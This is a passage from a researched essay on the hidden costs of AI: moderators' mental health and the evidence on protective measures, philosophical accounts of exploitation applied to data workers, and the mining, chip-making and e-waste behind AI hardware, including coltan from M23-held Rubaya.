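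None of these studies measured people's mental health before they became moderators. The closest to a before-and-after record is *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the outsourcer TaskUs followed 311 of the company's own moderators in a training programme meant to build resilience. They report that secondary traumatic stress, which comes from contact with other people's trauma, hardly changed, averaging 21.1 on a scale from 10 to 50 in the first three months and 21.2 about a year later. Burnout rose slightly.

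That is reassuring, but only 131 of the 311 completed the last survey. The published averages imply that those 131 started at 20.2 and the other 180 at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey, but others may have left because they were struggling. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological risk before hiring them, the first survey came two months into the job on average, and there was no comparison group.

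A more convincing study would test recruits before their first shift and then compare those assigned to disturbing material with those assigned to spam. An outsourcer that already screens applicants could do this at little extra cost. The work probably harms some moderators, and frequent exposure and poor working conditions probably both add to the risk, but the current evidence does not show how much of the illness in any group comes from either.

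### What protects moderators

Many companies offer tools that blur images or remove their colour. Savio and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such changes reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) found no such protection. Moderators also complain that the tools make accurate work harder. One told Abdelkadir and colleagues that she would miss violations if she could not see the image clearly, and that her accuracy score would suffer.

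Psychological techniques have done no better. *No evidence of protection* reports that imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass between oneself and the content did not reduce harm. In another experiment, cited by Savio and colleagues, experienced moderators felt more stressed after looking at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks.

The results for counselling are mixed. Middlesex University's press release *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025) says the international company's wellbeing service "made a real difference" to moderators' mental health. But in the paper itself, Spence and DeMarco found less secondary trauma among people who used the service and no significant difference in distress or wellbeing. Distressed people may be more likely to seek help, which would hide some of the benefit.

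Moderators' trust in counselling appears to matter more than whether it is available. Those who worried about confidentiality had much higher distress. Moderators in Africa interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues said that what they told counsellors reached their managers, and asked for therapists from outside the company. One calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day, while more than 200 worked on the shift.

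The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, recommends limiting exposure and ensuring adequate breaks in *Behind the screen*. None of the studies above tested a limit by giving some moderators shorter exposure than others. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of distressing content and illness, but most of their participants viewed it for four hours or less a day, perhaps because employers already limited exposure.

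### Letting software look first

Moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that software should remove the most extreme material before anyone sees it, and sort the rest so that moderators know what to expect. *Annotating with care, for care* (He, 2026) makes a similar case for data workers. It includes interviews with annotators in rural China, one of whom was assigned pornographic audio by her employer while she was pregnant. The recordings made her ill, and she eventually took low-paid leave because there was little other work.

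Whether automation reduces moderators' exposure to abuse depends on which posts the software handles. Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 abusive ones, and 20 moderators check 500 posts each. Each moderator sees about five abusive posts. If software clears 9,000 harmless posts, two moderators can check the remaining 1,000, but each now sees 50 abusive posts, and total exposure is unchanged. If the software instead deletes 80 of the abusive posts without review, total exposure falls by 80%, but it will also delete some posts wrongly and nobody will catch those mistakes.

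There is no good evidence that the automated moderation of 2025 and 2026 has reduced moderators' exposure to harmful material, because no study described here measured exposure before and after a company automated more of the work. The African survey suggests that exposure remained frequent for many people. Generative AI also creates new exposure, because adversarial testers have to read the abusive material they get models to produce.

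At the international company, moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly fared about as well as those who saw it less often, and only those who saw it every day were clearly worse off. This gives some reason to spread the work more widely rather than give the worst queues to a few people with longer breaks and special treatment, as one moderator in Africa suggested.

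## Exploitation: when is low pay a wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. Most philosophers accept that definition but disagree about what makes the advantage unfair. A court's ruling on who employed a moderator, or a psychiatrist's judgment of whether she is ill, doesn't settle whether anyone exploited her.

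Some treatment of workers can be recognised as wrong without a theory of unfairness. *The Exploitation of Work* (2016) points out that an employer who misinforms a worker about a job, or withholds wages she has earned, is guilty of deception or theft. If Mahlet Yilma Lemma really learned only in training what moderating Facebook involved, she has a complaint whatever the job paid.

It is harder to say what is wrong with low pay when a worker understands the terms and gains from the job. *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski, 2007) gives the example of a ship in distress whose master asked a nearby tug for help. The tugmaster offered a rope for £1,000. The master agreed, but later sued and got £800 back. The court found the bargain too unjust to let stand, even though it left him much better off than losing his ship. A badly paid job may be wrong in the same way, because the worker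 gains from it but should have gained more.

### Surplus labour, ownership and power

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx argues that an employer exploits workers when they work longer than it takes to produce the value of their wages. Suppose a worker takes six hours of a 12-hour day to produce goods worth her wage. The employer keeps what she produces in the other six. Marx's rate of exploitation is the surplus labour divided by the necessary labour, here 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. She accepts these terms because she owns no land or machinery and has to sell her labour to live. Her pay doesn't have to be low, so a well-paid engineer at a profitable firm can count as exploited too.

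Marx assumed that only labour creates new value, an idea economists have largely abandoned. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff showed that the same theory works just as well with corn in place of labour. G. A. Cohen argued that the charge of exploitation needs only a weaker claim, that workers make the things that have value and owners take some of that value. But children and sick people supported by taxes also receive some of that value, and few would say they exploit taxpayers.

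The economist John Roemer shifted attention from the workplace to ownership. On his account, one group exploits another if the second group would gain by leaving the economy with an equal share of its property and the first group would lose. Suppose one villager owns all ten looms in a village. Nine others work them for $2 a day each, and each loom they work earns $5 a day after materials. The owner makes 9 × $3, or $27 a day. If everyone had one loom, the weavers would earn $5 each, and so would the former owner if he wove. For Roemer, the injustice is the unequal ownership of the looms, which leads to the $2 wage.

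Roemer also required the group that gains to dominate the group that loses, but admitted he had no clear account of dominance. Vrousalis's *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (2013) makes dominance central. He argues that an employer exploits a worker by using her economic vulnerability to him to enrich himself from her labour. Vrousalis imagines someone stuck in a pit. A passer-by could easily pull him out but will do so only for a million euros or his signature on a sweatshop contract. The passer-by exploits him even if the man had a fair share of everything and had declined cheap insurance against falling into pits, so exploitation does not require unjust ownership.

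Employers can hold this power collectively. Vrousalis compares them to three weak thugs who can rob a man only because there are three of them. The one who demands the money uses the power of the group. A labeller in Nairobi may be free to leave any particular outsourcer but still have to work for another.

Richard Arneson objected that profiting from someone's need is not wrong in itself, since a sandwich seller profits from every customer's hunger. In his view, the seller does wrong only if the price is unfair. Vrousalis (2016) replied that this view misses some real cases of exploitation and reduces the concept to unfairness.

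### Fair prices and basic needs

If unfair terms are the problem, we need a standard for identifying them. One natural standard, an equal split of the gains, gives strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lost hiker in a desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water and values her life at $1 million. She receives 99.9% of the gains, so by this standard she is exploiting the seller.

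Alan Wertheimer proposed a different standard in 1996: pay is exploitative if it is lower than informed people under no special pressure would agree to in a competitive market. John Locke had used a similar idea in 1661. He argued that a merchant may sell corn for more in a port close to famine than in a well-supplied one, because the higher price is the going rate there. But a merchant who usually sells anchors for £100 may not charge a captain in distress £5,000.

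A competitive wage can still be very low where many people need work. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, quotes Ruth Sample's complaint that Wertheimer never explains why the market price is the fair one. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, adds that colonial rule, wars and unfair trade laws may have lowered the wage. But he thinks it would be unreasonable to ask an employer to work out and pay what each employee would earn in a just world.

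Sample and Snyder look instead at what the worker needs. Sample argues that someone who profits from others without helping to meet their basic needs fails to respect them. Snyder applies this idea to employment, arguing that an employer exploits a worker who depends on the job if her pay leaves her basic needs unmet and the employer could reasonably give up more of the gains.

The duty grows with the worker's dependence on the employer. Someone who hires a neighbour's child to wash a car does not owe the child a pension, but a full-time employer in a country without public support owes workers much more. The duty also varies with what the employer can afford. Snyder condemns Bill, a billionaire who keeps wages tiny to pay for his luxuries, but excuses Debbie, whose factory would close if she raised pay at all. Debbie still has to look for cheaper ways to help, such as subsidised meals or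 safer equipment.

This account works better for jobs, where a wage is often all someone has to live on, than as a general test of fair exchange. Two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and one rich person can cheat another in the sale of a yacht.

### The defence of low-paid outsourced work

According to *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, economists and philosophers have defended sweatshops largely by arguing that critics misunderstand the economics. Zwolinski, who makes this argument carefully, concludes that outsiders do wrong if they take sweatshop jobs away from willing workers without a strong enough justification, as bans, boycotts and costly regulation can do. He does not claim that the employers treat their workers well.

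Zwolinski begins by claiming that most workers choose these jobs. Noema describes Qaifa, a worker who was happy to get a factory job and found it much better than her alternatives. Critics answer that poverty leaves such workers no real choice. Zwolinski replies that a mugging victim also has little choice, but stopping him from handing over his wallet would not help him if it got him killed. Some workers may also misjudge the job because they don't know what it involves. Zwolinski proposes informing them, which would be easy in data work. An outsourcer could show applicants sample material, or at least describe it plainly, before they move to another country.

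Zwolinski infers from workers' choice of a job that it beats their alternatives. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. The trial of Sama's training and job referrals supports the same inference for labelling in Nairobi. But a company may have helped to make the alternatives worse. Zwolinski cites a 2000 report from El Salvador that found no union with a collective contract in any of 229 export factories, because employers fired and blacklisted organisers. He replies that someone looking for work now still has to choose among the jobs that exist, but he accepts that governments might have reason to limit such conduct when companies first arrive.

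A worker's choice also shows only what she expected of the job. If the job leaves her with post-traumatic stress, she may have been mistaken about whether it was her best option, and Zwolinski's argument no longer supports non-interference.

Removing a worker's best option usually leaves them worse off, but most critics want to improve the job, not remove it. Zwolinski and economists who agree with him reply that higher standards lead to job losses, because clients can buy elsewhere. Whether jobs are lost depends on how much room there is to raise pay.

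In the earlier example, a worker's output is worth $6 an hour after other costs. If she earns only $3 because few workers can leave, a rule requiring $5 still leaves the employer $1 an hour, so it has a reason to keep her. If competition has already raised her pay to $5.40, a rule requiring $6.50 makes the employer lose 50 cents an hour, and she may lose her job. The argument that pay rules lead to job losses is therefore most convincing where employers have the least power over pay.

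The client's budget matters too. OpenAI's contracts with Sama for labelling toxic text were worth about $200,000 when signed, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. Paying the labellers $2 an hour more would have added $32,000, or 16%. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but a rival outsourcer could have won the work by not paying it. A pay standard covering every supplier would remove that advantage. Zwolinski objects that such standards shut out firms that can't afford them and discourage companies from experimenting with their own.

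Zwolinski argues that, apart from the consequences, workers' choices concern survival and family and so deserve respect, much as religious choices do. Onora O'Neill sees coercion in offers that poor people cannot refuse. Snyder thinks this use of the word is too broad, since taking such a job can be a rational and voluntary decision. But respect for workers' choices also gives workers a claim against employers. The moderators who voted to form a union in 2023 made a choice about their work, and a company that punished them for it would be interfering with that choice.

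The remaining premise is that harming people or overriding their choices is wrong, other things being equal. Critics say other things aren't equal if the employer is exploiting the worker. In reply, Zwolinski draws on the nonworseness claim, which Wertheimer formulated but rejected. According to this claim, dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone if she agrees to the deal, gains from it, and nobody else suffers. Few people blame a company for buying no labelling in Kenya, so it seems odd to blame one that does something for Kenyans by buying it there, even if it could do more.

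One answer is to also blame the company that hires nobody. Another, which Snyder holds, is that hiring someone creates duties the employer did not have before. On the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Zwolinski imagines a company that would owe foreign workers a certain wage if it hired them but is willing to pay only a lower one. If the duty begins with hiring, the company can avoid it by hiring nobody, and the workers get nothing.

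This is a real problem for Snyder's view, but it does not prove that the low wage is fair. The tugmaster could also have sailed past, and that did not make his price fair. Berkey (2020) argues in *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* that the nonworseness claim cannot defend such jobs without taking a position on what morality requires.

Even when exploitation is wrong, it may be a mistake for governments to forbid it. Capping a rescuer's price helps the people in danger if he would still rescue them for less, but a price cap in a competitive market may just end the trade. Allen Wood suggests reducing people's vulnerability instead, for example by giving them enough support to refuse a bad offer.

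Zwolinski's defence therefore applies to a government or a boycott more than to the AI company. He says that sweatshop managers have the strongest reason to improve conditions, followed by the multinationals that buy from them. He denies only that low wages violate workers' rights, and he thinks an abusive manager exploits workers even if they would rather keep the job than lose it.

### Four workers compared

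The accounts can be compared using four cases. An annotator at an outsourcer in Nairobi earns about $1.50 an hour, well above the formal minimum wage, while the client pays the outsourcer $12.50 an hour. A Venezuelan accountant starts labelling photographs on a platform after inflation destroys the value of her salary. An American lawyer earns $95 an hour through an expert marketplace, writing rubrics for a system that may one day replace her. The author of a bicycle repair guide finds that an AI company has trained a model on it without asking or paying.

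| Account | Nairobi annotator | Venezuelan labeller | American lawyer | Web author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx: surplus labour | exploited | exploited | exploited | not exploited, since no one hired him |
| Roemer: unequal ownership | exploited | exploited | probably not | depends on his wealth |
| Wertheimer: unfair price | only if pay is below the competitive rate | only if pay is below the going rate | probably not | possibly |
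| Sample and Snyder: unmet needs | exploited if the employer could pay more | exploited if she relies on the platform | not exploited | not exploited |
| Vrousalis: power | exploited | exploited | exploited, on a strict reading | doubtful |

The gap between $1.50 and $12.50 does not settle the Nairobi case on any of these accounts, because the $12.50 also covers the outsourcer's other costs. On Marx's account, the employer's profit matters, however small. Wertheimer would compare the worker's pay with what other employers would pay her if they had to compete, and Snyder would compare it with what she needs. An outsourcer with thin margins may be in Debbie's position, while the client could afford to pay more but says it is not the employer. Snyder ties the duty to dependence, so a client that controls pay could share that duty even if a court ruled that the outsourcer was the sole employer.

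The Venezuelan's case depends on whether it matters that the platform did not cause the collapse. Vrousalis thinks it doesn't, just as it doesn't matter why the man is in the pit. For Wertheimer, the platform is like the corn merchant if it pays her the same as everyone else, and like the seller of the £5,000 anchor if it singles out Venezuelans for lower rates. In a similar example from Zwolinski, a builder charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down, and so profits from the crime without exploiting the owner.

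Marx's and Vrousalis's accounts are far from ordinary usage, as the lawyer's case shows. If the marketplace passes on 67% of its revenue, the client pays about $142 for her hour and the marketplace keeps $47 for costs and profit. On Marx's account, it exploits her if any of that $47 is profit. On Vrousalis's account, she is economically vulnerable simply because she owns much less than the marketplace. But in a version of Marx's theory that Roemer examined, people are exploiters if their income buys goods that took more labour to produce than they did themselves. Her hourly pay of about $95 would buy more than six hours of a rater's time at the American survey's median of $15, so by that measure she may be an exploiter herself.

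None of the accounts counts the risk of replacement as low pay. If her rubrics help to replace lawyers, most of the loss will fall on lawyers who never worked for the marketplace. The nonworseness claim covers only deals that harm nobody else, so it does not clearly apply to hers. A defender could say that ordinary competition doesn't count as harm, and that her refusal would change little if other lawyers did the work instead.

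The web author never agreed to anything, so the usual defence, that the worker consented, does not apply. But nobody used his poverty to make him write, and he still has the guide. Vrousalis notes that every gift is an unequal exchange, so paying nothing does not prove exploitation. The author can complain that the company took his work without permission, or that it should have paid what a licence would have cost. A fair market price might be thousands of dollars for a published book and a few cents for a forum answer.

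### Facts that change the verdict

Bargaining power matters on most of these accounts, so it is useful to know who sets the rate and whether the employer could pay more and still profit. In *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation*, the philosopher Ferguson describes a study in which people across the political spectrum saw exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes. By that standard, the case that a low wage is exploitative is weaker when the employer could not pay more and still profit than when it has a large profit margin.

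Whether workers' consent is valid depends partly on what they know about the job. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that many standard examples of exploitation are not wrong if the worker's consent is valid. On that view, an annotator who knows the pay, the material and the client has little ground for complaint, while one who learns the nature of the work only after signing has a strong one. Outsourcers that hide the client's name and the purpose of the labels make valid consent harder to establish, because someone might accept a rate of pay for labelling road signs but refuse it for training a weapon.

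Health risk can turn an apparent gain into a loss. Suppose a moderator earns $50 a month more than she could elsewhere and stays for two years, gaining $1,200. If the job then makes her too ill to work for six months, when she could have earned $240 a month, she loses $1,440, before counting the illness itself. The job was then harmful as well as badly paid, so the argument that both sides gained no longer applies. The evidence does not show how often moderation causes illness, so the number of such jobs is unknown.

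The ability to leave affects pay and the worker's power to refuse bad conditions. The American lawyer may have a practice to return to, while a foreign moderator whose permit depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she quits. Wood thinks public support that let people turn down bad jobs would remove much of what makes exploitation possible. Vrousalis thinks exploitation could continue even with a basic income, if someone with a modest living worked long hours for a richer owner who kept most of the product. But on his account, a worker who needs the job less is still less vulnerable. Kenya could strengthen foreign moderators' position without setting any wage, by letting them keep their work permits when they change employers.

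## Minerals, chip making and the idea of extraction

Extraction here means removing a resource from a place for gain made elsewhere, while the harm stays behind. A farmer whose stream turns red below a copper mine can complain that the mining company took the ore, sold it abroad and left her with the polluted water. Theories of exploitation, which concern dealings between employers and workers, have little bearing on her complaint because she never worked for the company.

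Ortega-Uribe explains that the Uruguayan ecologist Eduardo Gudynas defines "extractivism" narrowly, as taking natural resources in large volume or at high intensity, mainly to export them with little or no processing. Intensity covers the damage done to obtain each tonne, such as the rock moved or the chemicals spilled. Gudynas also coined a separate word, *extrahección*, for taking resources by violence and in breach of people's rights.

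Some materials in AI hardware fit his definition better than others. Central Africa exports tantalum as ore, known as coltan, while Congo refines much of its copper before exporting it. China produces nearly all gallium, a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and also makes many of the goods that contain it.

### From quartz to a server

An AI chip starts as quartz. A furnace removes the oxygen to leave silicon, which chemical plants purify until only about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Manufacturers melt the silicon in a crucible of very pure quartz, pull out a single large crystal and saw it into thin discs called wafers.

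A chip factory builds circuits on each wafer. It fills tiny holes with tungsten to connect the transistors to the copper wires above them. Films of tantalum stop the copper from seeping into the insulation, and cobalt coats some of the finest wires. Other plants attach memory chips, join the parts with tin solder and mount them on a circuit board. Tantalum capacitors on the board store small charges and release them when the processor suddenly draws more current. A copper heat sink goes on top, and the finished card goes into a server.

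| Material | Job in an AI server | Main mining countries | Main refining countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | wiring, heat sinks, power cables | Chile, DR Congo, Peru | China |
| Tin | solder | China, Indonesia, Myanmar | China, Indonesia |
| Tantalum | capacitors, films around copper wires | DR Congo, Rwanda, Nigeria, Brazil | China, Kazakhstan, Thailand |
| Tungsten | links between transistors and wires | China | China |
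| Gallium | some power converters, lasers for optical cables | by-product of aluminium ore | China |
| Cobalt | coating on the finest wires | DR Congo, Indonesia | China |
| High-purity quartz | crucibles for melting silicon | United States | United States, Norway |

The quartz crucibles used to melt silicon do not become part of the chip, so an analysis of a finished chip will not reveal them. But the industry relies heavily on quartz from one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024.

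### What one graphics card contains

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, analysed an Nvidia A100, the card that companies most often used to train large models between 2020 and 2023. They separated the heat sink, the circuit board, the main chip with its memory, and the power regulators. They ground up each part, heated it to drive off the plastic, and dissolved the powder in acid. They fed the solution into a hot plasma, in which each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness at those wavelengths shows how much of the element is present.

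The card weighs about 1.5 kilograms, of which 1,374 grams is copper. About 95% of the copper is in the heat sink. Iron comes next at 45 grams, then tin at 20, silicon at 13 and nickel at 11. The card contains 0.04 grams of gold and less than 0.02 grams of cobalt. The results list 32 elements but not tantalum, tungsten or gallium. The card may still contain these metals, because the researchers could not identify about 2% to 8% of each part's weight.

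To estimate the materials behind a training run, Falk and colleagues worked out how many cards the run would wear out. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so they used an outside estimate of 222 billion weights active at a time and 13 trillion tokens of training text. A common rule of thumb allows six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.73 × 10²⁵ calculations

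An A100 running at full speed for a year could do 9.8 × 10²¹ floating-point operations, so the run would occupy about 1,760 cards for a year. OpenAI reportedly got about 35% of full speed, which raises the number to 5,029. If a card lasts one year under this load, the run uses up all 5,029, which contain about seven tonnes of what the researchers class as toxic elements. If a card lasts three years, the run's share falls to about 2.3 tonnes.

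OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is equivalent to running some 6,500 cards for a year, about 30% more than Falk and colleagues estimate. They also leave out servers, cables and cooling equipment, which would add more metal.

Nearly 99% of the seven tonnes is copper, so the word "toxic" could mislead. Copper from mines and smelters can poison rivers, but the copper in a server's heat sink is harmless and can be sold as scrap. At the record price of $11,450 a tonne reported in The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*, the copper in those cards would be worth about $79,000.

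The weight of metal in a card is also a poor guide to the damage at the mine. If the ore is 0.6% copper, a mine has to process about 1,150 tonnes of it to get the copper for 5,029 cards. The same cards contain only 214 grams of gold, but if the ore holds one gram per tonne, a mine would have to process another 214 tonnes to get it.

*More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) compares the environmental damage from making graphics cards with the damage from running them, across 16 categories. For GPT-4's training, running the cards caused 96% of the effect on the climate, but making them caused 94% of the toxicity to people.

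It is uncertain whether newer graphics cards need more metal. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the impact of making 174 Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013. Carbon emissions per card rose, while metal depletion stayed roughly constant. But they assigned every card the same metal depletion for its casing, heat sink and circuit board, which by their figures account for more than 99% of an A100's total. Their method would therefore miss the extra metal in a heavier heat sink.

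### AI's share of the world's metal

Writers often link AI to mining in general terms. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* (2025), a Canadian policy paper, describes AI infrastructure as tied to extractive economies and conflict. How closely a given mine is tied to AI depends partly on how much of its metal goes into AI servers.

Chip makers may well depend on cobalt for their finest wires, but they add almost nothing to the demand for it. Ten million cards like the A100 would contain about 165 kilograms of cobalt, while the world mines well over 200,000 tonnes a year, mostly for batteries and alloys. Some data centres have lithium batteries for backup power, but many of those contain no cobalt.

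The same ten million cards would contain about 13,700 tonnes of copper, or 0.05% of the 27 million tonnes of refined copper the world used in 2024. Data centres need far more for cables, transformers and cooling. *AI Is Mining More Than Data*, an article from Vermont Law School's environmental law journal, puts the extra demand from AI at one million tonnes by 2030 and 3.4 million tonnes a year by 2050. The 2030 figure would be about 3% of world demand. Curation's *IEA warns of looming copper shortage threatens global clean energy transition* reports that the mining company BHP forecasts total demand of 52.5 million tonnes in 2050. If that forecast is right, AI's share would be 6.5%.

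Even a few per cent of demand can affect prices when supply is short. Langford reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects mined copper to fall about 25% short of needs by 2035. But the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes growth in demand for copper, battery materials and rare earths in 2025 to electric cars, batteries, power grids, wind turbines and solar panels.

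AI probably matters most for tantalum. Passive Components' *AI Servers Demand is Driving Tantalum Capacitor Price Hikes* reports that the capacitor maker Kemet raised its prices for the third time in under a year, citing demand from AI servers. Kemet's owner, Yageo, earned 13% to 15% of its revenue from AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to SemiMedia. Tantalum capacitors had brought in 21.7% of Yageo's revenue a few months earlier.

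From these figures, AI customers took about 14% of Yageo's tantalum capacitors if they bought the same mix of products as everyone else, and about 65% if they bought only tantalum capacitors. If 40% of the world's tantalum goes into capacitors and Yageo's customers are typical, AI's share of all tantalum is roughly 6% to 26%. The share by weight may be lower, since these percentages are based on revenue and AI servers use expensive types of capacitor.

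Servers may account for only a small part of the metal depletion caused by an AI service. Researchers in France assessed an image-generation service and found that users' devices and the networks accounted for more than 85% of it, according to getAbstract's *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services*.

### Coltan from Rubaya

The mines around Rubaya, in eastern Congo, produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group fighting with the support of thousands of Rwandan troops, captured them in April 2024. *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by the campaign group Global Witness, reports that traders pay M23 $4 and the Rwandan government $3 for each kilogram of coltan from the mines, and show their receipts at roadblocks. UN experts estimate that M23 collects about $800,000 a month.

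A man who works in the Rubaya mines told Global Witness that anyone who defied M23's orders would be beaten and fined. Global Witness also obtained evidence of children working there, and counted at least four deadly landslides since the takeover. In a statement on allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Amnesty International says the plunder of Congo's gold and coltan by M23 and Rwanda may amount to the war crime of pillage. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026) calls coltan Rwanda's "de facto reward" for its part in the conflict. If these accounts are right, Rubaya is a clear case of *extrahección*.

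AI did not start the war in eastern Congo, where fighting goes back nearly three decades. Global Witness says M23 at first showed little interest in minerals. In a September press release on allAfrica (2026), Global Witness makes the more limited argument that demand from AI could raise prices and make the mines more valuable to whoever controls them. This is plausible, but M23 charges by weight, so a higher price would increase its income only if miners dug more coltan or M23 raised its rate.

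Suppose AI servers use 10% of the world's tantalum, and Rubaya's output spreads evenly among buyers. Then $80,000 of M23's $800,000 a month comes from AI. If AI companies stopped buying tantalum, M23 might lose less than $80,000, because makers of phones and cars might buy the ore at a slightly lower price. The 10% share is a reasonable basis for dividing up the cost of compensation, but not for predicting the effect of a boycott.

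Rubaya is also unusually well documented. IIASA's *Impacts for half of all mining areas in world are undocumented* shows how rarely anyone could attempt even this rough calculation.

### How far a tonne can be followed

German scientists developed a test, called the analytical fingerprint, that compares the chemistry of an ore sample with that of known deposits to help identify where it came from. Global Witness reports that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test and has questioned its reliability.

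Most exporters have relied on ITSCI, an industry scheme that puts numbered tags on bags of ore to show that the ore has no link to conflict. Four traders told Global Witness that smuggled coltan from Rubaya got these tags too. One said he could telephone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. Rwanda's official coltan exports grew more than two and a half times between 2021 and 2025.

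ITSCI disputes the scale of the smuggling. UN experts estimated that traders were taking 120 tonnes a month into Rwanda after M23 captured the mines, which would total 960 tonnes from May to December 2024. ITSCI says its tagged exports rose by only 300 tonnes that year. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before the takeover, so the rise would not show the full amount smuggled.

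Seven companies exported nearly 85% of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and smugglers told Global Witness that at least five of these companies bought conflict coltan. Intermediaries shipped much of it through Dar es Salaam. Eight smelters, six of them in China, processed most of it. Smelters usually mix ore from several countries, and nobody can tell from a piece of finished tantalum which mine it came from.

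All eight smelters passed audits by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. Global Witness argues that the auditors could not have detected smuggling, because they don't know how much ore each mine sells to other smelters. The Initiative calls that criticism unfounded. It says Global Witness's trade data don't account for shipping delays, and that at least one shipment spent more than a year in a warehouse. Three of the Chinese smelters and the one in Kazakhstan deny processing conflict coltan.

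Tantalum goes from the smelters to a handful of capacitor manufacturers and then into electronics. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness connects to Rubaya, but the reports don't show which products contain metal from those smelters. There is strong evidence that Rubaya's coltan reached some of them, and some of that coltan's tantalum has probably ended up in AI servers, though no one can show that a particular tonne went into a particular chip.

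### Reporting rules and export controls

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American law, requires companies listed in the United States to investigate their use of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. They must disclose whether the metals may have come from Congo or its neighbours and may have financed armed groups. The law does not forbid companies from buying such metals, and it does not cover copper, cobalt or gallium.

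The European Union's rules cover the same four metals and require larger importers of ore or metal to check their suppliers. The rules do not require a company that imports finished servers to check the tantalum inside them. In 2025 the EU recognised the Responsible Minerals Initiative's audits, which all eight smelters had passed.

Apple told its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying these metals from Congo and Rwanda, because it had lost confidence in the industry's certification schemes. Global Witness questions how Apple can be sure this has worked, given that smelters mix their ore. In its 2024 report to the American regulator, Apple also stopped naming the smelters in its supply chain. Earlier lists had helped outsiders investigate.

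Governments also restrict exports of minerals, often for leverage. China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Such a ban can hurt importers because few countries refine these materials. For six major minerals including copper and cobalt, the top three producers had an average market share of 86% in 2024, according to National Sustainability News' *IEA critical minerals forecast*.

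Congo stopped exporting cobalt in February 2025 to raise the price, and replaced the ban with quotas that October. The quotas give the country more control over a resource that others had been buying cheaply, though they don't by themselves bring refineries or factories to Congo. The quotas matter much more to battery makers than to chip makers, who need only milligrams of cobalt per card.

### Chip and server factories

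Chip making exposes workers to solvents, acids and toxic gases. Hwang Yu-mi started working at a Samsung chip plant in South Korea as a teenager and died of leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. Her father spent more than a decade campaigning for recognition that the work had caused such illnesses. In 2018 Samsung apologised and agreed to pay up to 150 million won, then about $130,000, for each case.

South Korea's workplace safety agency followed about 200,000 chip workers over ten years and reported in 2019 that women in the industry were 1.55 times as likely to develop leukaemia as working women in general, and 2.3 times as likely to die of it. Earlier American studies had found more miscarriages among women in chip factories, and manufacturers phased out some of the suspected solvents.

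These findings come from older production lines. Newer factories enclose more of the process and use robots for more of the handling, which should reduce exposure, but maintenance workers still have to open the machines. Cancer can take many years to appear, so studies of today's AI chip workers could not yet rule out a risk.

There is much less evidence about the people who assemble AI servers. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company known for making iPhones, has earned more from servers and network equipment than from consumer electronics since mid-2025. China Labor Watch, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that temporary agency workers made up more than half the workforce at Foxconn's main iPhone plant, far above the legal limit of 10%. Researchers would need to visit the server plants to find out whether conditions there are similar.

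AI also competes with other products for factory space. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, made from stacked chips that exchange data with the processor very quickly. Micron, one of the three main producers, has said that this memory takes about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same storage. If a company moves 20 of every 100 wafers to it, ordinary memory production falls by 20%, and the high-bandwidth memory replaces only a third of the lost storage. By 2026 AI companies were buying so much memory that phones and computers became more expensive, which passed part of the cost of building chatbots on to people who never use them.

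### Electronic waste

People threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronic equipment in 2022, and formal recyclers handled only 22% of it, according to the UN's *Global E-waste Monitor 2024*. *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang et al., 2024) estimates that generative AI could add a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes from 2020 to 2030. In its highest scenario, generative AI adds 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, about 3% of the world total the UN expects by then.

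Using cards for longer is the simplest way to reduce this waste. But a data centre with limited electricity may earn more by replacing working cards with newer ones that do more calculations per unit of power. The old cards can still do less demanding work elsewhere if someone buys them.

The copper in old graphics cards makes them worth recycling, but it can also make the waste dangerous. Informal recyclers in some countries burn cables to extract the copper and breathe in the smoke. The people harmed are then in a different country from the data centre, much as with mining.

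### From ore to data and labour

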